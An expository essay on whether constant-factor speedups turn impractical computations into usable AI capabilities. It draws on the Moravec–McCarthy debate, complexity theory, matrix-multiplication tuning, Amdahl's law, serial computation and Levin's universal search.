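# Feasibility thresholds: when a constant-factor speedup turns an impractical computation into a usable AI capability

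## The argument and the reply

A feasibility threshold is the point at which someone who wants a computation done can afford to run it. Computer scientists know many procedures that would be useful if anyone could afford them, and people who study artificial intelligence disagree about how to describe what happens when one becomes affordable. On one view, a system gains a capability when it becomes affordable to use for a task, even if the only change is that its program runs ten times faster. On the other view, the system already had the capability and using it became cheaper. The choice affects how people forecast AI. If modest gains in efficiency can create capabilities, what AI systems do may change abruptly while every measure of efficiency improves smoothly. If they cannot, anyone willing to spend heavily on computing could have seen the change early.

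### A thirty-hour answer

Suppose a shipping company learns at noon that one of its ships must leave port at three o'clock with a different cargo. The company has a model that can work out a safe loading plan, but this takes 30 hours on its only machine. The plan is worthless after three o'clock, so nobody runs the model. Engineers then make the model ten times faster. The next time the cargo changes at noon, the plan is ready at three, just in time.

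The company now gets plans that it did not get before, but the model is the same, and so is the plan it would have produced after 30 hours. A cargo that was four times as hard to plan for is still four times as hard. Almost all the benefit came from going from a ninefold to a tenfold speedup. A ninefold speedup would have delivered the plan at twenty past three, and the company would have gained nothing. A hundredfold speedup would have delivered it in 18 minutes, which is worth little more to the company than three hours.

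### Compute, cost and budgets

Developers train a model by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model on a new input. Compute is the amount of calculation that either stage uses. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A language model's context length is the number of tokens (pieces of text or other input) it can take in at once. Longer inputs require more calculation and memory.

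The amount of computation therefore depends on the size of the problem. A program that compares every item on a list with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 items and about 2 million for 2,000 items, so doubling the list quadruples the work. A chip ten times as fast finishes each run in a tenth of the time, but doubling the list still quadruples the work. A constant-factor speedup like this one cuts time, memory or cost by a bounded multiple without changing how they grow with the size of the problem. That growth determines how much larger a problem the speedup makes practical.

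A budget is the most that a given user will or can spend, and it comes in four currencies:

- Time, meaning the hours for which the user can keep machines busy.
- Memory, meaning the storage a machine has free while it works. A program that is short of time finishes late. One that is short of memory often does not finish at all.
- Money. Developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rules out nearly everyone.
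- Delay, meaning the wait between the question and the answer. Ten machines that share 30 hours of work evenly cut the delay to three hours and use as much machine time as before.

The shipping company exceeded its delay budget but not the other three. A computation is feasible for a user only if it fits all four budgets. A usable capability is something a system can do within those budgets, whereas an in-principle capability is something it could do with unlimited time, memory and money.

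### The feasibility argument

The argument that a bounded speedup can create a capability has three premises and a conclusion.

1. For practical purposes, a system's capabilities are the things it does within the budget of the people who want them done.
2. Some useful computations cost slightly more than any of those people can or will spend.
3. A constant-factor speedup can bring such a computation within budget.
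4. So the system begins to do something that it did for nobody before, although its efficiency rose only by a bounded factor.

Premise 1 is a choice about how to use the word "capability". Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and a budget is an obvious condition to include. Everyday talk often leaves the budget out. People who report what a language model can do usually mean the trained weights, and they seldom mention which chips ran them. The two usages can be compatible. Before the speedup, the model could produce a loading plan in time for some later ship, but the company could not use it to produce one for this ship.

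Premise 3 is arithmetic. If a computation needs C units of a resource and the largest budget is B units, a speedup of s is enough when C/s ≤ B, so a tenfold speedup makes feasible every computation that previously needed between B and 10B units. But the speedup has to reduce use of the resource that was limiting the computation. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a program that needs 200 gigabytes of memory run on a machine that has 100.

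The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is an empirical claim. If no computation that anyone wants falls between B and 10B, a tenfold speedup makes existing uses cheaper but adds no new ones. A task that nobody had done at any price before the speedup, but that people took up soon after, would support the premise if the slow program gave the same results when run to completion. Buyers who were already paying the old price would be evidence against it.

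The word "begins" in the conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that the answer loses its value all at once at some deadline. A loading plan does lose its value that way, but comments on a novelist's draft lose a little value with every hour of delay, so a speedup brings the novelist a gradual gain. Even where every user has a hard deadline, the deadlines differ. If a hundred companies have deadlines spread between 3 and 30 hours for a plan that takes 30 hours to compute, the number using it will rise gradually as the speedup goes from one to ten, even though the plan becomes usable for each company all at once.

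### The more-compute reply

Some people object that the speedup created nothing, because someone could have had the same result earlier by using more compute. They may mean either of two things.

The weak form of the objection is that the result was already computable in principle, because the slow program would have produced it given enough time, memory and money. Running the slow program to the end on a few cases and comparing the outputs would test this. If they match, the weak form is true. If the slow program never produces the same output, however long it runs, then the improvement was more than a speedup, perhaps a better method or better training. The weak form is therefore useful for checking whether a supposed speedup really was one, but it fails as an objection to the feasibility argument. It is true of every pure speedup by definition, and it contradicts none of the argument's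 premises, which are about what people can run with limited time, memory and money. The weak form ignores those limits.

The strong form of the reply is that some real person or organization could have paid for the result at the time. This is a historical claim about a particular date and price, so it can be false. The best evidence for it is a record of someone doing the task before the speedup. A cost estimate below what some laboratory or government was already spending on computers also supports it, provided that the machines were available and the answer would have come in time to be useful. The evidence is against the claim if the price was above everyone's budget, or if the answer would have come too late however much anyone spent. The shipping company might have rented ten machines for the afternoon, but that would have helped only if the work could be divided into parts that run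 in parallel.

Where the strong form holds, premise 2 is false because the computation was already within someone's budget. The speedup changed only how many people could afford it. That change may be large, and it may surprise observers, since an actor who could have paid may never have thought the result worth the price. The strong form can often be tested directly on present-day models. Bengio and colleagues describe inference-time scaling, in which a system solves harder problems when it is given extra compute while running, so an investigator can buy that compute and see what the system does with it.

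### Moravec and McCarthy, 1976

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, made an early and blunt version of the feasibility argument in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He argued that AI's results were disappointing largely because its computers were about a million times too weak. He compared the problem to flight, which is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, but "with enough power anything will fly." He comes closest to premise 2 when he writes that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which the computers of the time made impractical.

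Moravec derived the factor of a million from a calculation about vision. He estimated that the human visual system handles ten images a second, each of a million points, and applies about a thousand simple operations to every point, or 10 billion operations a second. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of a million points has about 16 times as many, so it would take 160 seconds, "if storage constraints permitted it". The machine was therefore 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. Moravec then allowed that a computer need not apply every operation to every point, and lowered the factor to 100,000. A separate estimate, from the number of neurons in the brain and how fast they switch, again gave about a million. He admitted that his assumptions were rough, but he used them to estimate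 the price of matching a human being. He thought it would take a million small machines at about $1,000 each, or a billion dollars before the cost of connecting them, and he expected the same power to cost a million dollars ten years later.

John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory, replied that same month with a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He objected that there was no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times as powerful. He thought that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He called the sentence about known brute-force solutions "simply false". But he conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in speed.

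His last note proposes a way to test the more-compute reply. On Moravec's own figures, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on other work. On the KL-10, a newer machine, the run would take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, someone should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. A successful demonstration would still have left vision beyond the delay budget, as Moravec said, because a computer that takes nine hours per picture can't steer a robot. If the attempt failed, it would have shown that there was no working method yet to speed up. The test doesn't account for memory. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 held about 9.4 million bits, and a million-point picture at eight bits a point would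 have filled most of that. Even so, the test exposes an assumption of the feasibility argument, which is that somebody already knows which computation to run, since a speedup can't otherwise carry it over a threshold.

McCarthy kept to this position. In slides from 2004, he said that the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed would not bring human-level AI. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", and that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where he accepted that machines had reached the top by examining enormous numbers of positions, but regarded this as a substitute for understanding. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives much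 the same account of how machines succeeded at chess, crediting a handful of good ideas and "especially a ten-million-fold increase" in the move sequences a machine could explore. Moravec's description is the relevant one for someone who wants a strong opponent, while McCarthy's complaint concerns a different goal, a science of how thinking works.

The strong form of the reply appeared in 1998, when Moravec published a paper that again tied AI progress to hardware. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked whether the limit was set by the typical researcher's computer or by the best computer that any AI researcher could get. If it was the typical one, he argued, the field could speed up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer,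 and that in any case McCarthy and others had taught their students that they did not need one. He also reported that special hardware had disappointed him. A machine with 4,096 processors ran his robot program at about 40 million instructions per second (MIPS), while his desktop computer ran at 20.

Moravec then worked out an example. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that $100,000 a year pays for 100 MIPS at the start, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary machines would then reach human-level AI in year 20. If the field instead kept ten researchers and gave each a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware would be adequate in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error. But if they did, he wrote, few applications would be worth $10 million a year, and most users would wait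 several more years. During those years the strong form of the reply is true, because someone is running the system but almost everybody else who wants to use it can't afford to.

Albanie (2025), a researcher who evaluates AI systems, sides with Moravec in the essay *Reflections on 2025*, describing "quantitative increases in scale producing qualitative shifts in capability". The later record favours Moravec on one point, since the methods that succeeded use a great deal of computation. It does not refute McCarthy, because the methods changed along with the machines. Developers now train models for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but most of the leading models also use the transformer, a design that researchers published in 2017. Researchers in 1976 lacked that design as well as the computing power to run it.

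## Theory: how much a constant factor buys

A tenfold speedup lets a user handle a larger task in the same time, but how much larger depends on how steeply running time rises with input size. If running time is proportional to the length of the input, the user can handle an input ten times as long. If the program has to check every combination of its inputs, the same speedup may allow only three more items.

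### The largest affordable problem

Suppose that solving a problem of size n takes time c·f(n), where f describes how the time grows with n, and the constant c depends on the machine and the program's efficiency. Within a time limit B, the largest solvable size N satisfies f(N) = B/c. A speedup of s divides c by s, so the new largest size N′ satisfies f(N′) = s·B/c = s·f(N).

For a linear running time, f(n) = n, this gives N′ = s·N. For a quadratic running time, N′² = s·N², so the limit rises by a factor of √s, and for a cubic one it rises by a factor of ∛s. For an exponential running time, 2^N′ = s·2^N, so N′ = N + log₂ s. The speedup then adds a fixed number of items, however many the program could handle before.

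| Growth of cost | New limit | s = 3 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | s·N | 3 times N | 10 times N | 100 times N |
| Quadratic, n² | √s·N | 1.73 times N | 3.16 times N | 10 times N |
| Cubic, n³ | ∛s·N | 1.44 times N | 2.15 times N | 4.64 times N |
| Exponential, 2ⁿ | N + log₂ s | N + 1.6 | N + 3.3 | N + 6.6 |

A tenfold speedup raises the number of items a quadratic program can handle from 1,000 to 3,162, but raises an exponential program's limit only from 40 to 43. Attention, the step in which a language model compares every token with every other, takes quadratic time. The same formulas apply to memory, although a program's memory use and running time often grow at different rates.

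### Tasks just above the old limit

Raising the largest feasible task size from N to m takes a speedup of f(m)/f(N), where f is the running time. A 10% increase takes a speedup of 1.1 if running time is linear in task size, 1.21 if it is quadratic and 1.33 if it is cubic. If running time doubles with each added item and the old limit is 40 items, a 10% increase is four items and takes a speedup of 16. Doubling the limit takes speedups of 2, 4 and 8 in the polynomial cases and about a trillion in the exponential one. A speedup of 3 or 40 times therefore creates a usable capability only if somebody wants to do a task between the old limit and the new one, and that range is narrow when running time grows steeply.

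Even when people want such tasks, the change may be gradual. Suppose that the tasks people want range in size from one item to a million and are spread evenly over the six tenfold ranges, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on. A tenfold speedup of a quadratic program raises its size limit by a factor of 3.16, which covers half of one range and so makes another twelfth of the tasks feasible. If the speedup arrives as ten small improvements, each adds less than 1% of the tasks, and nobody would see a jump.

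A jump requires many tasks of nearly the same size. Some tasks have a size that users can't choose. For example, a Go board has 361 points, and a loading plan has to cover every container on the ship. If every user has a task of 3,000 items and a quadratic-time program can manage 1,000, an eightfold speedup raises the limit to only 2,828, so the program remains unusable for all of them until the speedup reaches ninefold and the limit reaches 3,000.

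When running time grows exponentially, larger tasks are harder to reach, but a constant-factor speedup can still make one practical. Suppose a program's running time grows as 2ⁿ and it takes an hour to handle 40 items. It then takes about six weeks for 50 items and 120 years for 60. A thousandfold speedup cuts the 50-item task to about an hour, which makes the program usable for someone who needs to handle exactly that many. The 60-item task still takes about six weeks.

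### Why complexity theory leaves constants out

Computational complexity theory, which studies how costs grow with input size, deliberately leaves out c. An algorithm runs in O(n²) time if its cost stays below some constant times n² for all large enough n, whether that constant is 2 or a trillion. The constant also changes with the chip and the programming language, so a theory that included it would need revising for every new machine. And for large enough inputs, a difference in growth rate outweighs any constant factor. If a cubic algorithm runs each step a million times faster than a quadratic one, it is still slower once n exceeds a million.

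Many theorists still use the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed in 1965. It equates the problems people can feasibly solve with those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most n^k steps, up to a constant, for some fixed k. The table above shows part of its appeal. If computers double in speed twenty times, the largest input a quadratic program can handle in a given time grows about a thousandfold, while the largest input for a 2ⁿ program grows by 20 items.

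The thesis that an algorithm is feasible exactly when it runs in polynomial time leaves out three things that matter to someone with a budget: the constant factor, the size of the exponent and the size of real inputs. It classes an algorithm that takes n^200 steps as feasible, although two items would already take about 10^60 steps, and one that takes 2^(0.00001n) steps as infeasible, although a million items would take only about a thousand.

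Richard Lipton and Ken Regan call an algorithm "galactic" if it has an excellent growth rate but nobody will run it on any data on Earth. An extreme example is an algorithm for graph minors, which tests whether a large network contains a given small one after some links are deleted and others contracted. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed small network, but when that network has just four points, the constant factor exceeds a tower of exponents made of 65,536 twos. A milder example is the method with the best proven growth rate for multiplying two whole numbers, which David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2019. It uses a Fourier transform in 1,729 dimensions, and they hope that refinements might make it practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

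Suppose a simple algorithm takes time a·n^p on n items and a sophisticated one takes b·n^q, where q is smaller than p but b is larger than a. The two take equal time at n = (b/a)^(1/(p−q)), and the simple algorithm is faster below that size. If the exponents are 2 and 1.5 and b is 1,000 times a, the sophisticated algorithm is faster only above a million items. Making the simple algorithm ten times faster moves the crossover to 100 million. Tuning can therefore keep an algorithm with a worse exponent faster at every size people use.

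Better growth rates often matter in practice. Sorting a million items takes about 10^12 steps with an algorithm that needs n² steps, but about 20 million with one that needs n·log₂ n, which is 50,000 times fewer. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices, which lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, is in practical use. Later methods that build on it have exponents below 2.4, but they are galactic algorithms, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

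Some galactic algorithms do become practical. Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data, for his doctoral dissertation at MIT in 1960. They outperformed the other codes of the time, but decoding them took too much computation for the hardware, and engineers largely ignored them. Researchers rediscovered them in 1996, and many applications use them today. This history fits the feasibility argument well, since the computation required kept a useful method out of service for decades. Cheaper hardware contributed to the revival, but so did the success of turbo codes, which other researchers introduced in 1993. Turbo codes rely on similar decoding, and they renewed interest in Gallager's idea.

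### Naam and Gwern on constants in AI

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern argues that constant factors matter for AI, in response to Ramez Naam, a technology writer who had used complexity theory to argue against a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence. Naam's premise was that most real problems don't scale linearly. Computational chemists can buy trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s, but their problems are still hard because even the fastest and least accurate methods need computation that grows quadratically with problem size. Naam argued by analogy that if the difficulty of designing intelligence also grows quadratically, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

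The formulas support a more optimistic view of computational chemistry than Naam's. If the computation required grows with the square of a molecule's size, a trillionfold increase in computing makes the largest feasible molecule a million times larger. The problem may still be hard at the new limit, but chemists can do a great deal below it. Naam's case is much stronger for the exact simulation of quantum systems, where the computation required grows exponentially with size and a trillionfold increase in computing adds about 40 units to the largest feasible system.

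The 70% figure comes from the quadratic row of the table. Doubling the designer's ability raises the limit by √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But this assumes that the original team could build only an AI as intelligent as itself, when it has just built one twice as intelligent. Starting from what the team did build, the same rule gives 2 × 1.41 = 2.83 for the next AI. Later generations improve by less each time and approach a ceiling of 4. Naam's follow-up post does assume that an intelligence of 1 can build an intelligence of 2, and presents a reader's chart in which growth levels off for almost any nonlinear difficulty. Gwern objects that the model holds computing resources fixed. If every generation has ten times as much computing to work with, the quadratic model levels off at 40 instead of 4.

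Gwern also breaks the wider argument from complexity into a chain of premises. One premise is that if an agent can solve a task only at small sizes, the best agent will solve it only at slightly larger sizes. Gwern replies that complexity classes leave out constants by design. Optimised code, good use of a chip's fast memory and specialised hardware can together improve performance by "multiple orders of magnitude", so two agents whose computation grows at the same rate may differ twofold or tenfold in the size of problem they can handle. Gwern finds it hard to call that difference slight, but grants that the growth in computation will still matter eventually.

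The arithmetic supports Gwern when running time grows polynomially, up to the cube of the input size. A thousandfold speedup makes the largest feasible input 32 times larger if the growth is quadratic and ten times larger if it is cubic. If the growth is exponential, the same speedup adds only ten items, so Gwern relies on a separate point, that people seldom need an exact answer to the worst possible case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is notoriously hard in theory. Yet solvers have found exact answers for as many as 85,900 cities and, by 2007, a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. These results are persuasive replies to Naam, but they owe much to better methods and to accepting an approximate answer, so they are weak evidence that a bounded speedup alone creates capabilities.

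Gwern adds that a slight advantage can be decisive in a competition. A chess program rated 476 points above its opponent should score about 94% in a single game and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. When a slight advantage can decide the outcome, a user may value a small increase in reachable size far more than the table indicates.

### How large the constants are

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) measured how much tuning can speed up ordinary software. Its example program multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers. In the standard method, each entry of the answer is a sum of n products, and the answer has n² entries, so the computer performs n³ multiplications. The researchers started with a few lines of Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, and improved the program in stages. *A New Golden Age for Computer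 Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) charts the results.

| Version of the program | Speedup over Python | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | – |
| Rewritten in C | 47 | 47 |
| Loops run in parallel on many cores | 366 | 7.8 |
| Memory use arranged to suit the caches | 6,727 | 18.4 |
| Instructions that process many numbers at once | 62,806 | 9.3 |

Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the same figures, 47 and 62,806, from the published article. None of these steps changes the cubic growth in running time.

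An MIT course uses a version of the experiment with matrices of 4,096 rows and columns. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, lists 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours, for the Python program and 1,156 seconds for the C version. Changing the order of the loops cut this to 178 seconds, although the program performed the same multiplications. Compiler settings cut it to 55 seconds. The fastest version in FastCode's *mxm demo*, a set of slides on the same exercise, takes 0.39 seconds and is 53,292 times as fast as the Python program. The totals and individual steps differ from the published ones, as expected, because constant factors vary with the machine and the compiler.

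Someone who needs the product within a minute can't use the Python program but can easily use the tuned one. Someone with six hours who wants a larger matrix gains much less, because the limit rises only by the cube root of 53,292, or about 37.6 times, from 4,096 rows to about 154,000. At eight bytes a number, each matrix of that size fills about 190 gigabytes, and the computation needs three of them, so on most machines memory would limit the matrix size well before time did.

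Hennessy and Patterson caution that the example exaggerates the usual gap, since a programmer would normally call a library that specialists had already optimised. They think many programs could run 100 to 1,000 times faster. The example shows that speedups far above tenfold are available without new mathematics, which supports the premise that a speedup can bring a computation within budget. But the speedup didn't create a new capability, because anyone who needed fast matrix multiplication could already use the library instead of a six-hour Python program.

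MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a summary from the laboratory where Leiserson works, traces some of the waste to adapting existing code to new purposes. A programmer who needs to recognise a spoken yes or no may take a program that recognises many words and restrict it to two. If twenty such adaptations are layered, each 80% as efficient as purpose-built code, the program runs at 0.8^20 of its potential speed. The summary gives this slowdown as a factor of 100, though the calculation yields about 87.

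Hardware can also provide a constant-factor speedup. Hennessy and Patterson report that Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks, was on average 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor across six common workloads. It was also more than 80 times as energy-efficient, so users limited by electricity gained more than those limited by time.

Leiserson and colleagues expect future gains from software, algorithms and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the steady progress that came from shrinking transistors. If they are right, some speedups will arrive in large steps, and one large step is more likely than a series of small ones to make a group of similar tasks feasible all at once.

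### An exponent of 1.9992

A famous theoretical advance of October 2026 has almost no practical effect. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook solution sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two markers inwards from the ends to search for a pair that cancels it. Each of the n searches takes up to n steps, so the running time is quadratic. For decades nobody improved on this by more than factors that grow like powers of log n. Theorists came to assume that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

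Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM conjecture with an algorithm that solves 3SUM for integers of ordinary size in O(n^1.9992) time. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the underlying algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The method first converts the list of integers into a network with two large groups of points and one small group. It must then find which of certain pairs of points in the large groups share a neighbour in the small group, which means calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. A known recursive method calculates every entry of such a product, but the new algorithm follows only the branches of the recursion that contribute to an entry it needs. The proof shows that these branches are few enough to lower the exponent.

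If the constants were equal, the new algorithm would be faster than the textbook one by a factor of n^0.0008. For a list of 10^12 numbers, which would fill about eight terabytes, that factor is 1.022. On a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, the textbook algorithm would take about eleven and a half days, and the new one would save about six hours. In the time the textbook algorithm takes, the new one could process a list about 1% longer. The speedup would reach a factor of two only when n^0.0008 = 2, at n = 2^1250. That is roughly 10^376, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

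The constants also differ. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous" and the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form". On the list of 10^12 numbers, a constant just 3% larger than the textbook algorithm's would cancel the gain. Even the logarithmic savings of earlier decades look better at this size, because one factor of log₂ n is about 40, before counting constants.

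The exponents may well fall further. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect improvements, and they left out some slightly faster versions because those were much more complicated. For lists of real numbers, they already have an exponent of 1.998, which lowers the list length needed for a twofold saving to 2^500. For now, the refutation changes what theorists believe about a family of problems but doesn't make any 3SUM task practical for users. Tuning the matrix program cut a six-hour wait to less than half a second while leaving its exponent at 3. For the new 3SUM exponent to give the same speedup, the list would have to contain about 10^5,908 numbers.

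## Theory: when more compute can replace a speedup

The owner of the six-hour Python program could have shortened the wait with more machines instead of better code. The program multiplies 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, and a machine can calculate any entry of the answer without knowing the others. To match the fastest version, which ran 53,292 times faster, the owner could in principle rent 53,292 machines and have each calculate about 315 of the 16.8 million entries. At a dollar per machine-hour, billed by the second, this would cost about $6, the same as running the program on one machine. In practice, sending every machine its rows and columns would probably take longer than the 0.4 seconds the fastest version needs to finish.

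The strong form of the more-compute reply is that somebody could have bought the result before the speedup. For that to be true, the price has to be within somebody's budget, and that buyer has to be able to use the extra machines. The $6 bill shows that a low price alone isn't enough. The price also usually rises with the number of machines. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, estimated that two processors sharing a memory would take 2.2 times as much hardware as one and do only 1.8 times as much work. Each unit of work would then cost about 22% more.

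### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one machine. A share s of the work is serial, meaning it has to run one step after another, and the rest divides evenly among N machines. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N, so the speedup is 1/(s + (1 − s)/N). If 1% of the work is serial, 100 machines give a speedup of 50, 1,024 machines give 91 and 10,000 give 99. The speedup can never exceed 1/s, which is 100 in this example, because adding machines doesn't shorten the serial work.

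The number of machines the shipping company needs to finish its 30-hour computation within the three-hour deadline depends heavily on the share of the work that must run serially.

| Serial share | Time for the serial part | Machines needed to finish in 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 10 |
| 1% | 18 minutes | 11 |
| 5% | 1 hour 30 minutes | 19 |
| 9% | 2 hours 42 minutes | 91 |
| 10% | 3 hours | no number is enough |

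If 10% of the work is serial, that part alone takes the full three hours and leaves no time for the rest. This is the clearest case in which more compute can't replace a speedup. The company would miss the deadline no matter how many machines it bought, but making every step ten times faster would deliver the plan on time on a single machine.

Amdahl based his paper's argument on the computers of his day and gave no formula. Those computers spent about 40% of their instructions on managing data. He thought this work was sequential, and that designers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that parallel machines could raise throughput by five to seven times at most.

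*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports that three physical simulations at Sandia National Laboratories, with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8%, ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 for those shares. The reported speedups were higher because Gustafson's group made the simulations larger as it added processors. The parallel part grew with the machine while the serial part stayed about the same size, so the serial share shrank.

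Both calculations are right, but they apply to different goals. Extra machines can provide a finer simulation in the same time almost as well as a faster program can, as long as there is enough memory. The shipping company has a fixed cargo and wants a shorter wait, so Amdahl's limit applies to it in full.

### Work that has to happen in order

For some problems the serial share may be close to 100%. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, while in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors help only with the easy ones.

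Their formal definition uses networks of logic gates arranged in layers. A problem is parallel if a network can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of log n and at most polynomially many gates per layer. Otherwise it is inherently serial. One of their examples is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a row of cells repeatedly changes according to eight fixed rules. To find row 1,000, a computer generally has to work through the rows before it. Extra hardware can sometimes replace layers, but the number of gates may then grow exponentially and soon exceed any hardware budget.

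Liu and colleagues assume, without proving it, the widely held belief that some polynomial-time problems are inherently serial. They also note that the definition concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. A weather service or a robot designer may therefore get by with more processors even where the theory rules out an exact parallel solution.

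The distinction matters for language models because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The model can take more serial steps by writing out a chain of reasoning, in which each new token depends on the earlier ones. A user can also use compute to generate many short chains and take a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) analyses when voting over short chains can replace a longer chain. In one puzzle, a network has two separate paths of length L, and the solver must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. A solver that can only look up a point's neighbours always succeeds with L − 1 lookups. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time.

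The proof covers this simplified solver, not an actual language model, but tests on leading reasoning models also found majority voting ineffective below a minimum chain length. For another family of networks, Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared voting with step-by-step reasoning on a long task, giving a Gemma 3 model the same number of tokens for each. Voting did much worse, although repeated sampling is highly competitive in some other domains, such as mathematics.

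### Too little memory

Waiting longer doesn't help when a machine has too little memory, but there are two ways around the shortage. One is to divide the data among several machines, which works if they don't have to exchange it too often. The other is to store less and recompute the rest when it is needed.

Suppose a program runs 100 stages, each producing a one-gigabyte result, and then needs all the results again in reverse order. Storing them all takes 100 gigabytes of memory. If the program stores only every tenth result and recomputes the others when needed, it uses about 20 gigabytes and runs no stage more than twice. A user with spare time can therefore run the program with about a fifth of the memory.

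In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that recomputation can in theory reduce memory much further. His theorem applies to the multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes on several tapes. Any computation that takes t steps on such a machine can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). For a trillion steps, ignoring constants, that is about 6 million units of memory. The previous general result, from the 1970s, gave t/log t, or about 25 billion units.

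Saving memory this way takes extra time. Williams divides the computation into blocks, each of which depends on a few earlier blocks, and recomputes those whenever a later block needs them. With a trillion steps, there are about 158,000 blocks in sequence. If recomputing one block means recomputing two earlier ones, and so on back to the start, the number of recomputations can double at nearly every block, and the computation would then take too long for anyone to wait for the result. The theorem also doesn't extend to every program on an ordinary computer, which can jump to any address in its memory. The 20-gigabyte example therefore supports the more-compute reply better than the theorem does, because the user can wait the extra time.

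### A search that has existed since 1973

The weak form of the reply, that the result was already computable in principle, doesn't account for any of these limits. An algorithm published in 1973 by the computer scientist Leonid Levin shows how much else someone who gives this reply would also have to accept.

Levin's universal search applies to any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number or a loading plan that meets a list of safety rules. It runs every program at once and checks each output, stopping at the first correct answer. A program l bits long gets a 2^(−l) share of the running time, so shorter programs get more. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) states that if some program of length l solves the problem, universal search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its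 answer.

The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program. But the constant is huge. If the best program were only 100 bits long and took a millionth of a second, the bound on the search time would be about 40 million billion years. Useful programs are usually thousands or millions of bits long.

Under the weak form, every capability with checkable answers has existed since 1973. Any better program written since then for such a problem is, mathematically, only a constant-factor speedup of Levin's search. Anyone who accepts the weak form would therefore have to dismiss most of the field's inventions, along with faster chips and tidier code. The feasibility argument is informative only when its supporters say how large the factor is, because "constant-factor" can describe a new discovery as well as a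 tuned program.

Hutter found an algorithm with a much smaller factor. For any well-defined problem, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with a provable time bound, plus some additional terms. One of these is the fixed time it spends searching for a proof that the fast program is correct. If the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, Hutter's bound on that time is more than 10^302 steps. He offers the result partly as a warning about notation that hides constants.

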